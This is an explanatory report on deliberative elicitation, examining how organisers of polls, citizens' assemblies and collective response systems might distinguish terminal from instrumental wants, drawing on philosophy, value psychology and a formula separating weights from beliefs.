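# Terminal and Instrumental Will in Deliberative Elicitation: Telling Ends from Means in What the Public Says It Wants

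## What deliberative elicitation tries to find out

Deliberative elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want after giving them information, time and, usually, the chance to talk with one another. Governments use it when preparing laws, and the United Nations has used it in peace negotiations. Its organisers hope for better answers than quick reactions, but even a careful answer can be hard to interpret, because people want some things for their own sake and others only for the results they expect.

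*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with nuclear power. A person says that nuclear reactors should not exist. They believe reactors cause cancer, and they don't want people to die slow and painful deaths. This remark is a *stated position*, the answer a person gives on a policy or action before anyone interprets it. It expresses an *instrumental want*, something a person wants because they believe it helps bring about something else they want. The wish that people not die slowly and painfully is a *terminal want*, something a person wants for its own sake. If the person learned that reactors do not cause cancer, they would lose this reason for opposing them but would care as much as before about how people die. Someone else might give the same answer because they think splitting atoms is wrong in itself (an invented case). Their answer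 would then express a terminal want.

The distinction is far older than the paper. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates asks whether people wish for the thing they do or for the object of doing it, giving the example of a patient who drinks medicine on a doctor's orders. Polus, the other speaker, replies that the patient wants the health. The words "terminal" and "instrumental" were also in use before 2023. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes someone setting out to buy chocolate who hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock, so the drive, the car and the car keys immediately stop serving a purpose. Konya and colleagues do not claim that the distinction is new, and they refer to earlier research on values and goals. Their contribution is to apply it to the tools now used to consult large populations, as part of a wider argument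 about keeping governments, companies and AI systems in line with what people want.

### Will

Konya and colleagues hope to measure what they call *will*, starting from Thomas Hobbes's account in the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes says that a person who is deliberating thinks of the good and bad consequences of an action in turn, and feels drawn to it and then averse to it, until they act or decide that it is impossible. The will is the last of these feelings, "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". Earlier inclinations that the person did not act on do not count, and the last appetite does not have to be sensible. Hobbes rejects the older definition of will as "rational appetite" because it would mean that nobody could act voluntarily against reason, and he says that animals deliberate and have wills too.

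Hobbes's will attaches to one action at one moment. Konya and colleagues (2023) extend the idea considerably, defining a person's will as the complete set of their final, deliberate judgements across all possible futures, which determine what they voluntarily do in every situation. They justify the extension by pointing out that technology and social organisation amplify small acts. Pressing a button can launch a rocket, for example, so it seems reasonable for a person's will to cover the distant results of their acts as well as the immediate ones.

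Extending will from acts to whole futures matters for distinguishing ends from means. Hobbes's wording implies that a patient who swallows a bitter medicine wills the swallowing, because that is the act, while Socrates holds that the patient wills the health. If will covers whole futures, it includes both the swallowing and the health, and we can ask which depends on the other.

Will in this sense is narrower than preference. Konya and colleagues count a preference as will only if it results from deliberation, concerns the future and motivates voluntary action, which excludes the tastes a person reveals while swiping idly through a social media feed. They conclude that an organiser can detect will only by observing voluntary acts whose effect on the future both sides understand. A vote in an election meets this condition, but an answer to a survey that nobody intends to use does not, even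 if it is sincere.

Aviv Ovadya, one of the paper's co-authors, explains his misgivings about this vocabulary in an appendix. "The will of humanity" could suggest a single body with coherent goals, and "signal" could suggest that it is enough to measure that will mainly by poll, without the context that a deliberative process supplies. The formal definition avoids the first problem by defining the will of humanity as the set of everyone's individual wills, which may conflict. The second problem remains, and it bears directly on how the formats below record people's answers.

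### How the main formats work

James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the *deliberative poll* in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public on an issue, then invite them to spend a weekend discussing it. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, explains the motive by "rational ignorance". A citizen has little reason to put effort into a public question, so an ordinary poll picks up surface impressions of headlines. Participants therefore receive balanced briefing materials that lay out the arguments for and against given policy proposals (Fishkin and Luskin, *The Academic debate*). They talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts in plenary sessions, and then answer the survey again. Organisers read the change between the two surveys as the way public opinion would move if the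 public were well informed. Sometimes they also survey people who did not attend, to separate the effect of the weekend from that of outside events. The poll thus records participants' stated positions on proposals before and after the weekend.

A *citizens' assembly* takes longer, meeting for between five and thirty days over weeks or months. The organisers choose around 100 people by a lottery that matches the group to the wider population. Members study material from an advisory group, question experts and affected groups (and can ask for others), discuss the evidence and vote on what to recommend. According to the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview*, they begin by defining the values that will guide their deliberations, and they write the recommendations in their own words. Defining values brings an assembly closer than a questionnaire to asking about ends, but the assembly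 gives the public authority a list of things to do.

Konya and colleagues use the Irish assembly of 2016 to argue that a citizens' assembly can stand in for an informed public. Its members spent five weekends on the constitutional amendment that made abortion largely illegal, and 64% of them supported terminations without restriction up to twelve weeks of pregnancy. In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the amendment. The match is striking, but it is a single case. Campaigners also used the assembly's report to inform voters before the referendum, so the referendum result is not an independent check on the assembly's vote. Both figures measure positions on abortion law, but not what people wanted the change to achieve.

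*Collective response systems* trade some of this depth for more participants. Konya and colleagues estimate that assemblies and deliberative polls involve on the order of 100 people, and these online tools on the order of 10,000. Participants answer a prompt in their own words and then evaluate one another's answers. The software alone doesn't make the participants representative, but Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, notes that organisers can select them by lottery when involving everyone is impractical.

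In Polis, an open-source system, people submit short comments and vote on the comments of others. *Bridging Systems* (2023) explains that Polis then groups participants by their voting patterns and shows how much support each comment has within each group. To find comments that appeal across the divide, it sorts participants into two groups and multiplies the share of support in one by the share in the other, which favours comments that neither group rejects. In a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, one comment has the support of 95% of one group and 25% of the other, while a second has the support of 60% of each. Both average 60%, but the first scores 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

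Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public on how to regulate Uber. The organisers invited stakeholders such as taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and reached other citizens through social media. Participants split into two opposing camps at first, but points of agreement emerged as more people took part. Audrey Tang, who led the process, took these points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the talks led to new regulations.

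Remesh, a commercial system, works more like a conversation between a moderator and a crowd. A live session typically lasts about an hour and includes around thirty rounds of question and response. In each round a participant may submit one answer, and then judges a random selection of other people's answers, sometimes by agreeing or disagreeing and sometimes by choosing between two. Since nobody can read everything, a statistical model fills in the votes that participants did not cast. The moderator sees estimated agreement for each answer, overall and by demographic group. The United Nations mission in Libya held such sessions with people from both sides of the war while military leaders negotiated a ceasefire. In Libya, as in Taiwan, organisers told participants how the results would feed into decisions, and for Konya and colleagues this is what makes a vote on a sentence evidence of will.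 (Konya himself works for Remesh, so his account of it is an insider's.)

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces both systems to the "will matrix", a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future. Each cell records how well the statement fits what the person wants. "Nuclear reactors should not exist" and "humans should not die slow and painful deaths" could each be a column, but the table does not mark the first as a means to the second. Konya and colleagues, who set out the matrix in their own paper, concede this in a footnote and suggest that a fuller representation might need to be a graph, with links from instrumental wants to the terminal wants they serve.

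### Why the terminal part matters

Konya and colleagues give two reasons for wanting to know which statements express ends. The first is that people can be mistaken about what they want. Konya and colleagues call a part of someone's will misinformed if it would change once the person understood reality perfectly. For example, a voter might oppose a tax law because they believe it will raise their taxes, when it would in fact lower them. Because an instrumental want depends on a belief about what leads to what, they conclude that the instrumental part of will is the part "most susceptible to being misinformed". Hobbes had already observed that deliberating requires looking ahead along a chain of consequences, and that hardly anyone can see to the end of it.

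This claim is only about how exposed each kind of want is to error. People with accurate beliefs have instrumental wants too, and there is nothing wrong with those wants. The paper also does not treat terminal wants as immune to error. It treats the distinction as a scale, and advises anyone measuring will to prioritize the parts that are terminal and well informed.

Konya and colleagues' other reason for focusing on terminal will is that they suggest it may help people find agreement. On a divisive issue, most statements split the participants, and few could win strong support in every group. Participants may not submit any of those few, or they may submit one that looks divisive only because some of them have the facts wrong. In the reactor example, a vote on whether reactors should exist would divide people who think that reactors cause cancer from people who do not, but both groups would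 probably vote the same way on slow and painful deaths.

The suggestion is plausible, but the paper argues for it without testing it, and it can work only where people's ends converge. The paper itself acknowledges that individual wills can conflict directly. For example, Alice may want to marry Bob, who wants to marry Carol, and correcting anyone's beliefs might not remove that conflict. The Taiwanese case does not settle the matter either. Opposing camps came to agree, but the votes alone do not show whether they did so because they shared ends or because they shared a judgement about which rules would work.

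Konya and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting terminal will and distinguishing it from instrumental will is "itself a non-trivial challenge". They speculate that a chatbot could help by repeatedly asking participants why they want something, but existing formats mostly collect positions and votes, in which the two kinds of want look alike. Can anyone reliably tell them apart? If not, what may an official or a researcher infer from a public preference that rests partly on a mistake about the facts?

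## What it is to want something for its own sake

To want something for its own sake is to want it for what it is, rather than for some further result. Philosophers have found that the phrase covers several different ideas, and they disagree about cases as ordinary as a wedding ring and a fur coat. This makes it hard for an organiser to apply the definition directly to survey answers.

### Being wanted and being good

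Christine Korsgaard separated two of these ideas in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983). One distinction is whether people value a thing as an end (a final good) or as a means (an instrumental good). The other is whether a thing has its value in itself (an intrinsic good) or gets it from some other source (an extrinsic good). Philosophers had often used "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental", which mixes the two distinctions.

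Korsgaard's best-known example, which Tucker discusses in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one. They might list the coat with travel or peace of mind among the things they have always wanted, so they seem to want it as an end. Yet it would be odd to say that the coat has its value in itself, because nobody would think about coats at all if human bodies did not react to cold. Korsgaard concludes that something can be a final good and still be only extrinsically good.

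An organiser needs only the distinction about how people value things. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) describes a miser who values money for its own sake, although its worth lies in its uses, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although it has no value. Both have terminal wants. Reporting that participants want something for its own sake therefore describes the participants, so the organiser need not decide whether they are right to want it.

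Langton also finds a gap in Korsgaard's account. A man called Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it for the sake of something else, so on Korsgaard's wording the ring ought to be a means. But he isn't using it to bring anything about. Langton therefore reserves "instrumental" for things people value for the sake of their *effects*, and treats this as one kind of valuing for the sake of something else. Rudolph's attitude to the ring is then neither terminal nor instrumental.

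*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on the same topic, describes such cases differently. It holds that what we value in a memento, and value in its own right, is the connection to someone we care about. Shelly Kagan goes further with the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, suggesting that people could reasonably value it for its own sake because of its history. Tucker replies that if the pen is valuable because of what it helped to achieve, and that role was valuable because of the achievement, then the pen's value derives from the value of something else. If a final good is one whose value does not derive from anything else, the pen cannot be one. Tucker proposes calling its value sentimental.

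Tucker's argument is about value, but it applies fairly well to wants too. Suppose a visitor wants a museum to keep the pen. She cares about it because of its connection to emancipation, so it seems wrong to say that she wants it just for what it is. She also doesn't expect keeping it to lead to anything else. No forecast about the pen's effects would change her mind, though proof that it was a forgery might. Wants like hers can therefore depend on factual beliefs without being instrumental.

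These cases allow a more exact definition. A person has a terminal want for something if they want it at least partly for what it is, not only for what it leads to, belongs to or stands for. An instrumental want, as before, depends on what they expect the thing to help bring about. A want can fit both descriptions or neither.

Terminal wants need not be noble, strong or lasting. Konya and colleagues distinguish wants that come from ethical values from wants that come from cravings, and treat this distinction as separate from the one between terminal and instrumental wants. Their examples are a person who would like humans to stop eating animals and a person who would like tiramisu to be widely available. The person who craves tiramisu may want it for no further reason, while someone may oppose eating animals only because they think it warms the climate. Konya and colleagues also separate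 stable wants from quickly changing ones. Someone canבriefly crave something for its own sake, or stay attached to a political party for life as a means to something else.

### Parts of an end

Suppose four musicians want to perform a string quartet, and one of them wants to play the violin part well. Booking a hall helps cause the performance, whereas playing the violin part is some of the performance itself. The violinist therefore wants to play it as a constituent of the end. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), call this a "realizer" desire, because its object would realise, or amount to, what the person wants for its own sake.

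John Stuart Mill relied on the same idea in *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he says that people want music and health for themselves, as ingredients of happiness, and not as means to "a collective something termed happiness". This goes a little further than the violin example, because a musician could want to play the part only for the quartet's sake. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* also distinguishes things that are of ultimate concern from things that contribute value to something larger. So a person can want something as part of an end without wanting it for itself.

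The difference between a constituent of an end and a means to it affects how we should interpret the reasons people give. Suppose two people both say, "I want jury trials because I want a fair legal system." The first believes that juries convict fewer innocent people than judges do. Evidence about error rates could change her mind, and she would accept any other procedure that did as well. The second thinks that being judged by fellow citizens is part of what makes a legal system fair. His reason doesn't depend on error rates, and a more accurate procedure without citizens would not give him what he wants. An organiser who records both answers as "juries as a means to fairness" has misinterpreted the second person's answer.

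Konya and colleagues define the instrumental parts of a person's will as the things the person believes are "necessary conditions (or means)" to the terminal parts. These are different things. Nobody can recover from an illness without first being ill, but nobody falls ill in order to recover. A bus is a means of getting to the polling station even for a voter who could walk. Their reactor example does involve necessity, because if reactors give people fatal cancers, a world without slow and painful deaths has to be a world without reactors. But most policies are means to ends that could be reached another way. Someone can support a carbon tax to cut emissions while knowing that regulation would cut them too, and a definition based on necessity would leave out this instrumental want. It is safer to ask only whether the person believes that the thing helps.

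The graph that Konya and colleagues suggest for representing wants would also need links to show when one thing is part of another or symbolizes it. Without them, the graph would misrepresent the second supporter of juries as having a theory about error rates.

### Mixed and conditional wants

The same person can want the same thing in more than one way, and Langton sees nothing to rule out any combination. A gardener may grow vegetables both to save money and because she likes growing them. Konya and colleagues allow for this by treating the distinction as a scale, but they don't say what the scale measures. It could measure how much of a person's support for something is for its own sake, which would put the gardener somewhere in the middle. Or it could measure how many steps separate a want from an end, so that clean air would be closer to the terminal endpoint than an emissions standard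 is. These measures can differ. If a person wants clean air only because it prevents asthma, clean air is one step from an end but not even slightly terminal. The gardener's case matters most for interpreting answers, because correcting her belief about the savings would remove some of her support for growing vegetables and leave the rest.

Other wants hold only under a condition. Langton finds a model in Immanuel Kant, who thought that people always value happiness for its own sake but that it is good only when a good will accompanies it. She considers different explanations of this dependence. Happiness might help people to do their duty, in which case its value would be instrumental. Or good people might deserve to be happy, and then happiness would depend on the good will without being a means to anything. She thinks that desert is Kant's main reason. (Korsgaard's Kant has a different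 one, that happiness becomes good because a person of good will chooses it.)

Kant was discussing what is good, but wants can have the same structure. Suppose a resident loves her town's annual festival and wants it to continue, but only as long as her neighbours still want to hold it. Their willingness is a condition of her want, but she wants the festival for its own sake, not to please them. A shopkeeper who wants it to continue only as long as it brings in customers has an instrumental want, because he wants the festival for the sake of his sales. If a survey found that the neighbours were tired of the festival and that visitors had stopped spending, both might withdraw their support. So a want that disappears when someone learns new facts is not always instrumental.

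People also want to restrict how an end is achieved. Someone may want fewer burglaries and also want the police not to torture suspects. The wish about torture is a constraint, which rules out one way of reaching the goal without adding another goal. It can be terminal, if she thinks torture is wrong whatever it achieves, or instrumental, if she objects because tortured suspects make false confessions. The will matrix can record a constraint only if one of its statements mentions how the goal is reached. A participant who endorses "Burglary falls by half" may still be horrified if the police use torture to achieve it.

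### How a means becomes an end

Mill uses money to explain how a want can change from instrumental to terminal. He holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to account for people who seem to want other things for their own sake. He says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth is only that of the things it buys. But because people associate money so closely with getting what they want, many come to want it for itself. Their wish to possess money can then be stronger than their wish to use it, and can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things it would buy. Mill says much the same about power and fame, although he grants that these also bring some immediate pleasure.

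Mill thinks virtue can, and should, come to be wanted for its own sake in the same way. People first value it because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain. Someone who has learned to love virtue for itself goes on wanting it even when it does not have its usual good results. Mill approves of this because he thinks nothing else makes a person so great a blessing to others, whereas the love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to those around them.

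Mill tried to fit these examples into his theory by saying that the miser wants money as *part* of his happiness. G. E. Moore rejected this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he says that Mill's admissions about money and virtue are in "naked and glaring contradiction" with Mill's argument that pleasure alone is desirable because people desire nothing else. Moore may well be right, but the dispute is about whether happiness is the only end, so someone who rejects Mill's theory of happiness can still accept his observation that people come to want money for itself. Mill supports that observation by appealing to self-observation and the observation of others, which makes the change believable but doesn't show how common it is.

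Since wants can change in this way, the origin of a want does not settle what kind of want it is now. Imagine a woman who grew up under a dictatorship and learned to hide her letters because informers read them. Forty years later the informers are gone and she expects no harm if a stranger reads her post, but she still wants nobody to read it. Her history explains why she wants privacy, but it doesn't follow that she wants it only as protection against informers. An official who dismissed her view because the danger had passed would be making that mistake. The change can also go the other way. A man who used to swim for pleasure may now swim only because his doctor told him to.

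Mill also points out that people often begin doing something for a reason and continue from habit after the reason has gone, so we may will from habit "what we no longer desire for itself". Someone who has always opposed a policy may keep opposing it after every benefit they expected from doing so has disappeared, without caring about the matter for its own sake. If a person says they would still want something without its expected effects, the answer may therefore reflect habit rather than a terminal want. Since will has to come from deliberation, a habitual answer might not count as will until the person has thought it over.

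Philosophers differ about what happens when a means becomes an end. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, examines the thesis that an instrumental desire at least partly consists of the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. If that is right, the miser's old want for money could not survive without his belief that money buys things, and a new want for money has replaced it. Mill writes as if a single want had changed its character. An organiser does not need to choose between these accounts, because what the miser wants now is the same on both. John Dewey and Henry Richardson add that people also revise their ends while working out how to achieve them, which makes it even more important to record the date of any finding about what someone wants.

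A related puzzle is whether an instrumental want that rests on a mistake is really a want. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) describes someone who sees a plastic apple, takes it for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Intuitively, the person does want to eat it. But if a theory of desire is meant to identify the desires whose fulfilment is good for people, it should exclude this one. Attributing to the person a desire to eat that apple, or a desire for something tasty plus a false belief, makes little difference to predicting what they will do. Someone recording stated positions has to count the desire for the apple, because the participant will sincerely say that they want it, but someone advising on what to serve for lunch should pay more attention to the wish for something tasty.

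### Money, jobs, privacy, the vote and sovereignty

Public consultations regularly concern things that some people want as an end and others want as a means. The people below are invented, but their positions are not unusual.

Two people oppose a tax on savings. One is counting on the money to heat her house when she retires, and a guarantee of free heating would satisfy her. The other has no plans to spend his savings and dislikes seeing the balance fall. She wants the money instrumentally, while he wants it terminally, as Mill's miser does. A third person might never intend to spend his savings but want them for the sense of security they bring him now, which is also an instrumental want.

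A town is about to lose its factory, and residents say they want to keep the jobs. One of them wants her job for the wages, and a secure income from elsewhere would do just as well. Her neighbour values the work itself. He wants to spend his days making things alongside people he knows, and he would turn down the same income without the job. A third resident thinks earning one's living is part of a self-respecting life, and she wants her job as part of that life. Compensating the town with cash payments would satisfy the first resident but not the other two.

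People also differ in why they want privacy. A patient objects to a national database of medical records because an insurer might use it to raise her premiums. A law that reliably prevented this would answer her objection. Another patient doesn't want strangers reading about his illness, even if he never finds out and nothing happens as a result. His want is terminal, so promising him that the data will cause no harm doesn't address it.

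The right to vote is harder to classify. Someone who wants it in order to get a better government wants it instrumentally, and may lose interest after moving to a district where one party always wins. Someone else might still want to vote there. She might value having a say for its own sake, which would make her want terminal. Or she might say that having a vote is part of being an equal citizen, or that it stands for her equality as Rudolph's ring stands for his marriage. In ordinary conversation she would probably say all of these at once, and she may never have had a reason to distinguish them.

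People often want national sovereignty for mixed reasons. A fisherman wants it instrumentally if he wants his country to control its waters because he expects it to set more generous quotas than an international body would. Another supporter wants it terminally if she wants her country's parliament to make the rules even if the international body would make better ones. Many people presumably want it in both ways, and some want it for its own sake only as long as the government is democratic. Any of these people might naturally say, "We should control our own waters."

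### Rokeach's two lists and Schwartz's data

The same object can be an end for one person and a means for another, so we shouldn't expect to sort wants into ends and means by listing their objects. A well-known psychology survey appears to do that. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), Milton Rokeach presented 36 values in two lists of 18. The terminal values are desirable states of existence, such as equality, family security and a world at peace. The instrumental values are desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or polite. Respondents rank the values in each list by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives.

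Rokeach uses "instrumental" in a different sense from the one in this report. He put honesty on the instrumental list because it is a way of behaving, whatever a person's reason for caring about it. Someone who would be honest even when it would do them great harm has a terminal want for something on Rokeach's instrumental list. Rokeach was aware of some of this, and recognised that people can treat any terminal value as instrumental to another.

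Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky investigated whether people's answers reflect the division between terminal and instrumental values. In *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987), they analysed ratings of Rokeach's 36 values by 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, using smallest space analysis, which turns the correlations between ratings into a map. If people who rate equality highly also tend to rate social justice highly, the two values appear close together. If the division affects how people rate values, the terminal and instrumental values should occupy separate regions. Schwartz and Bilsky extended the work to Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States, and reported in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) that the type of goal, terminal or instrumental, distinguished values in all samples.

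A much larger study, Schwartz's *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), reversed this finding. It drew on 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, most of them schoolteachers and university students. Schwartz's new survey listed 30 terminal values, phrased as nouns, and 26 instrumental values, phrased as adjectives. The maps grouped values by the motives they express, such as security, achievement or concern for other people's welfare. He found no evidence of the division between terminal and instrumental values.

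He suspected that the earlier result came from the layout of the questionnaire. Respondents rate one list and then the other, and the way they use the scale may shift in between. If some people rate more generously on the second list, its values will correlate with one another regardless of their meaning, and they will appear close together on the map. The new survey reduced this problem by having respondents start each list by choosing and rating their most and least important values, which gave them fixed points for rating the rest.

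More direct evidence came from a study by Weishut (1989), described by Schwartz, in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, 16 of which appeared both as a noun and as an adjective. The two versions received almost the same importance ratings, fell in almost the same places on the map and correlated in almost the same way with the teachers' backgrounds and attitudes. These results suggest that the grammatical form of a value makes little difference to how people respond to it, although the same teachers rated both versions, so a wish to be consistent may explain part of the match. Schwartz asked whether the distinction between terminal and instrumental values was worth keeping in empirical work, and replaced it in his own definition of values with the broader word "goals".

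That is a good reason not to sort public wants by their wording or subject, but it is not evidence that people lack ends and means. Schwartz asked respondents how important each value was to them, but not why. One teacher might give equality the highest rating because she thinks it reduces crime, and another because he thinks people ought to be equal. Their ratings would be identical, so a map built from such ratings could not separate them.

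## How wants and beliefs combine in one answer

Schwartz's respondents only had to say how much they cared about each value. Judging a policy also requires a prediction, because people usually support or oppose a policy for what they expect it to do. Someone scoring a ban on nuclear reactors has to decide what matters to them, predict what the ban would change, and combine the two into a single number. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) use the term *normative-empirical conflation* for this merging of a normative judgement about what should happen with an empirical prediction about what will.

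In their example, Alice, a member of the public, rates replies that a language model might give to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the replies that she thinks will improve their chances. But Alice has no medical training, she may lack some of the context, and well-meant advice can backfire, so her ratings may favour replies that make survival less likely. She would have the same difficulty rating general rules for the model, since she would have to predict each rule's effects.

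Alice may know what she wants and what she is only guessing, but her answer merges the two because she has only one rating to express both.

### A formula for support

In an appendix, Konya and colleagues write this down as a formula. They start from possible futures. An action makes some futures more likely and others less likely, and a person's support for it depends on how much they want each future and how far they think the action changes its probability. The change is the probability of the future if someone takes the action, minus its probability if nobody does: Δp(f | a) = p(f | a) − p(f). (The paper prints the last term as p(a), but p(f) is meant.)

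Nobody could ask a person about every possible future, so the paper replaces futures with *objectives*. For now, an objective is an outcome such as "fewer people die early", which any given future either achieves or doesn't. If a person's liking for a future is roughly the total of their liking for the objectives it achieves, their support for an action becomes:

φ(h, a) ≈ Σⱼ φ(h, j) × Δpₕ(j | a)

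- φ(h, a) is how strongly person h supports action a.
- φ(h, j) is how much h wants objective j. This is the *weight* that h gives the objective.
- Δpₕ(j | a) is how much h believes the action changes the chance of achieving j. A value of 0.4 means that h expects the chance to rise by 40 percentage points. The small h is there because the belief is h's own and may be wrong.
- Σⱼ means that we add up the results for all the objectives.

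Suppose a resident is considering a plan to close her street to cars. She gives quiet a weight of 0.5 and the survival of the local shops a weight of 1. She thinks the plan would raise the chance of a quiet street by 0.6 and lower the shops' chance of surviving by 0.2. Her support is 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2, which is 0.1. On a survey she would look almost indifferent, although she cares a good deal about both.

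People also care about some features of an action regardless of its results. Konya and colleagues add a second sum for these, multiplying the weight of each value by the degree to which the action upholds it. The previous section's objection to police torture could go in this sum if the person thinks torture is wrong in itself. The second sum contains no forecast of results, so learning more about results should not change it.

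The formula is precise enough to show where the problem arises, but it is a simplification, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge by writing "≈". It adds objectives one at a time, which does not suit conditional wants. The resident who wants her town's festival to continue only while her neighbours want it has no fixed weight for "the festival continues". An organiser would have to treat the festival and the neighbours' willingness as one combined objective. The formula also makes support proportional to probability, whereas some people refuse even a small chance of a catastrophe. Konya and colleagues use the formula to motivate their method of consultation but do not test whether people's answers follow it.

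### Two people with the same score

Anna and Ben are invented, and so are their numbers. Both score a ban on nuclear reactors at 0.4.

| | Weight on avoiding early deaths | Believed effect of the ban on that chance | Weight on having no reactors, as such | Stated score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Anna's score comes entirely from her forecast: 1 × 0.4. Ben thinks the ban would make no difference to early deaths, so that part of his score is zero. But he objects to reactors as such, and the ban would certainly remove them, which gives 0.4 × 1. (It makes no difference to the total whether we treat the absence of reactors as an outcome that the ban makes certain or as a value that the ban fully upholds.)

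Now suppose that the ban would actually lower the chance of avoiding early deaths by 0.1, perhaps because coal plants would replace the reactors. If we replace Anna's and Ben's beliefs with the true figure, Anna's score becomes 1 × −0.1 = −0.1 and Ben's becomes −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. Anna's informed preference, the position she would hold if her relevant beliefs were correct, is mild opposition, while Ben's is support. An official could truthfully tell Anna that the ban defeats her purpose, but could not truthfully tell Ben the same.

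Ben was wrong about the facts too, and correcting them lowers his support by 0.1. His position still depends on evidence, even though he has a terminal want. If the ban lowered the chance of avoiding early deaths by 0.5, his corrected score would also be −0.1, and he would oppose the ban even though he disliked reactors as much as before.

The official sees only two scores of 0.4, which many other combinations of weights and believed effects would also produce. Even with a single objective, a weight of 0.8 and a believed effect of 0.5 would give 0.4, as would a weight of 0.5 and a believed effect of 0.8. The official also can't tell from the score whether a person wants more or less of something. One person might support a new visa scheme because he wants more immigration and expects the scheme to increase it, while another might support it because she wants less immigration and expects the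 scheme to reduce it.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. The data fit several explanations equally well, and more of the same data will not help. Suppose an organiser asks Anna about ten policies that bear on three objectives. She gives ten answers, but they depend on three weights and thirty beliefs, one for each pairing of policy and objective. Each additional policy adds one answer but three more unknown beliefs. Surveying more people doesn't help either, because each person has their own weights and beliefs. Adding up everyone's scores also adds up their forecasts, a problem discussed in the next section.

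### What should change when a belief changes

The corrected scores are based on the assumption that new information about deaths would change Anna's and Ben's beliefs but not their weights. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky explains why that is reasonable with the example of someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her living has a value of 1 and her dying a value of 0, the expected value is 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. In the formula, the weight is 1 and penicillin raises her chance of living by 0.6, so support for giving it is 0.6.

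If her sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the sibling should stop wanting to give it to her but still want her to live, because that wish never depended on a belief about penicillin. Yudkowsky says that instrumental values change "in unison" with beliefs of fact. He is describing an ideal decision-maker, so this is a standard of consistency, not a finding about how people behave. Mill's observation about habit suggests that people can fall short of it. Yudkowsky also doubts that the mind clearly distinguishes instrumental from terminal values, since, as moral beliefs, "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel much the same.

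People can stop acting on a want even when it is terminal rather than instrumental. Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin if saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, because that consequence would matter more, but he would still want her to live for her own sake. A change in beliefs should not change the weight on a terminal want, but it may change support for a particular action.

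The weight a person gives an objective can also depend on their beliefs. Yudkowsky notes that someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to realise that they want less crime mainly for the sake of human lives and happiness. If an organiser lists "less crime" as an objective, the weight that person gives it depends partly on what they think crime does to people. The formula therefore separates wants from beliefs only to the extent that the chosen objectives are ends. In the example, Ben objects to reactors as such, but a real participant with the same weight of 0.4 might be worried that reactors help governments build bombs.

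To represent beliefs like these, we need to record how one thing leads to another. Yudkowsky points out that his penicillin model has no instrumental values because its actions lead straight to final outcomes. Instrumental values reappear only when the model includes a network of causes. The graph that Konya and colleagues suggested in 2023 as a fuller version of the will matrix would be such a network.

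Suppose Anna's graph runs from the ban to lower exposure to radiation, and then to fewer early deaths. She thinks the ban would raise the chance of lower exposure by 0.8, and that lower exposure would raise the chance of avoiding early deaths by 0.5. Multiplying the two gives her belief of 0.4. If a researcher shows her that the second link is wrong, the graph shows that lower exposure and the ban should lose their appeal, while avoiding early deaths should matter to her as much as before. A table would list three separate numbers without showing which to revise. But the graph requires more information than the table, because the organiser has to find out what Anna's links are.

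### What choices reveal about beliefs

Economists have long hoped to infer people's beliefs from their choices, without asking them. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains that this approach is appealing because it is meant to find the beliefs on which people are ready to act. The approach's central result is a theorem Leonard Savage published in 1954.

Savage considers choices between *acts*, where an act determines what a person receives in each possible *state* of the world. For example, one act pays $100 if the river floods this year and nothing if it doesn't. He proved that if a person's preferences among all such acts meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if they gave each state a probability and each payoff a utility, then picked the act with the highest expected utility. The theorem also appears to determine these numbers. Only one set of probabilities fits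 the person's preferences, and the utilities are fixed except for the zero and unit of their scale, as with temperature.

This looks like the separation that Anna's score could not provide. Someone is offered a choice between a bet that pays $100 if the river floods and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she takes the first, she presumably thinks a flood is more likely, because the prize is the same. Two of Savage's conditions support this reading. Her preference between two payoffs must not reverse in any particular state, such as a flood, and the event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize.

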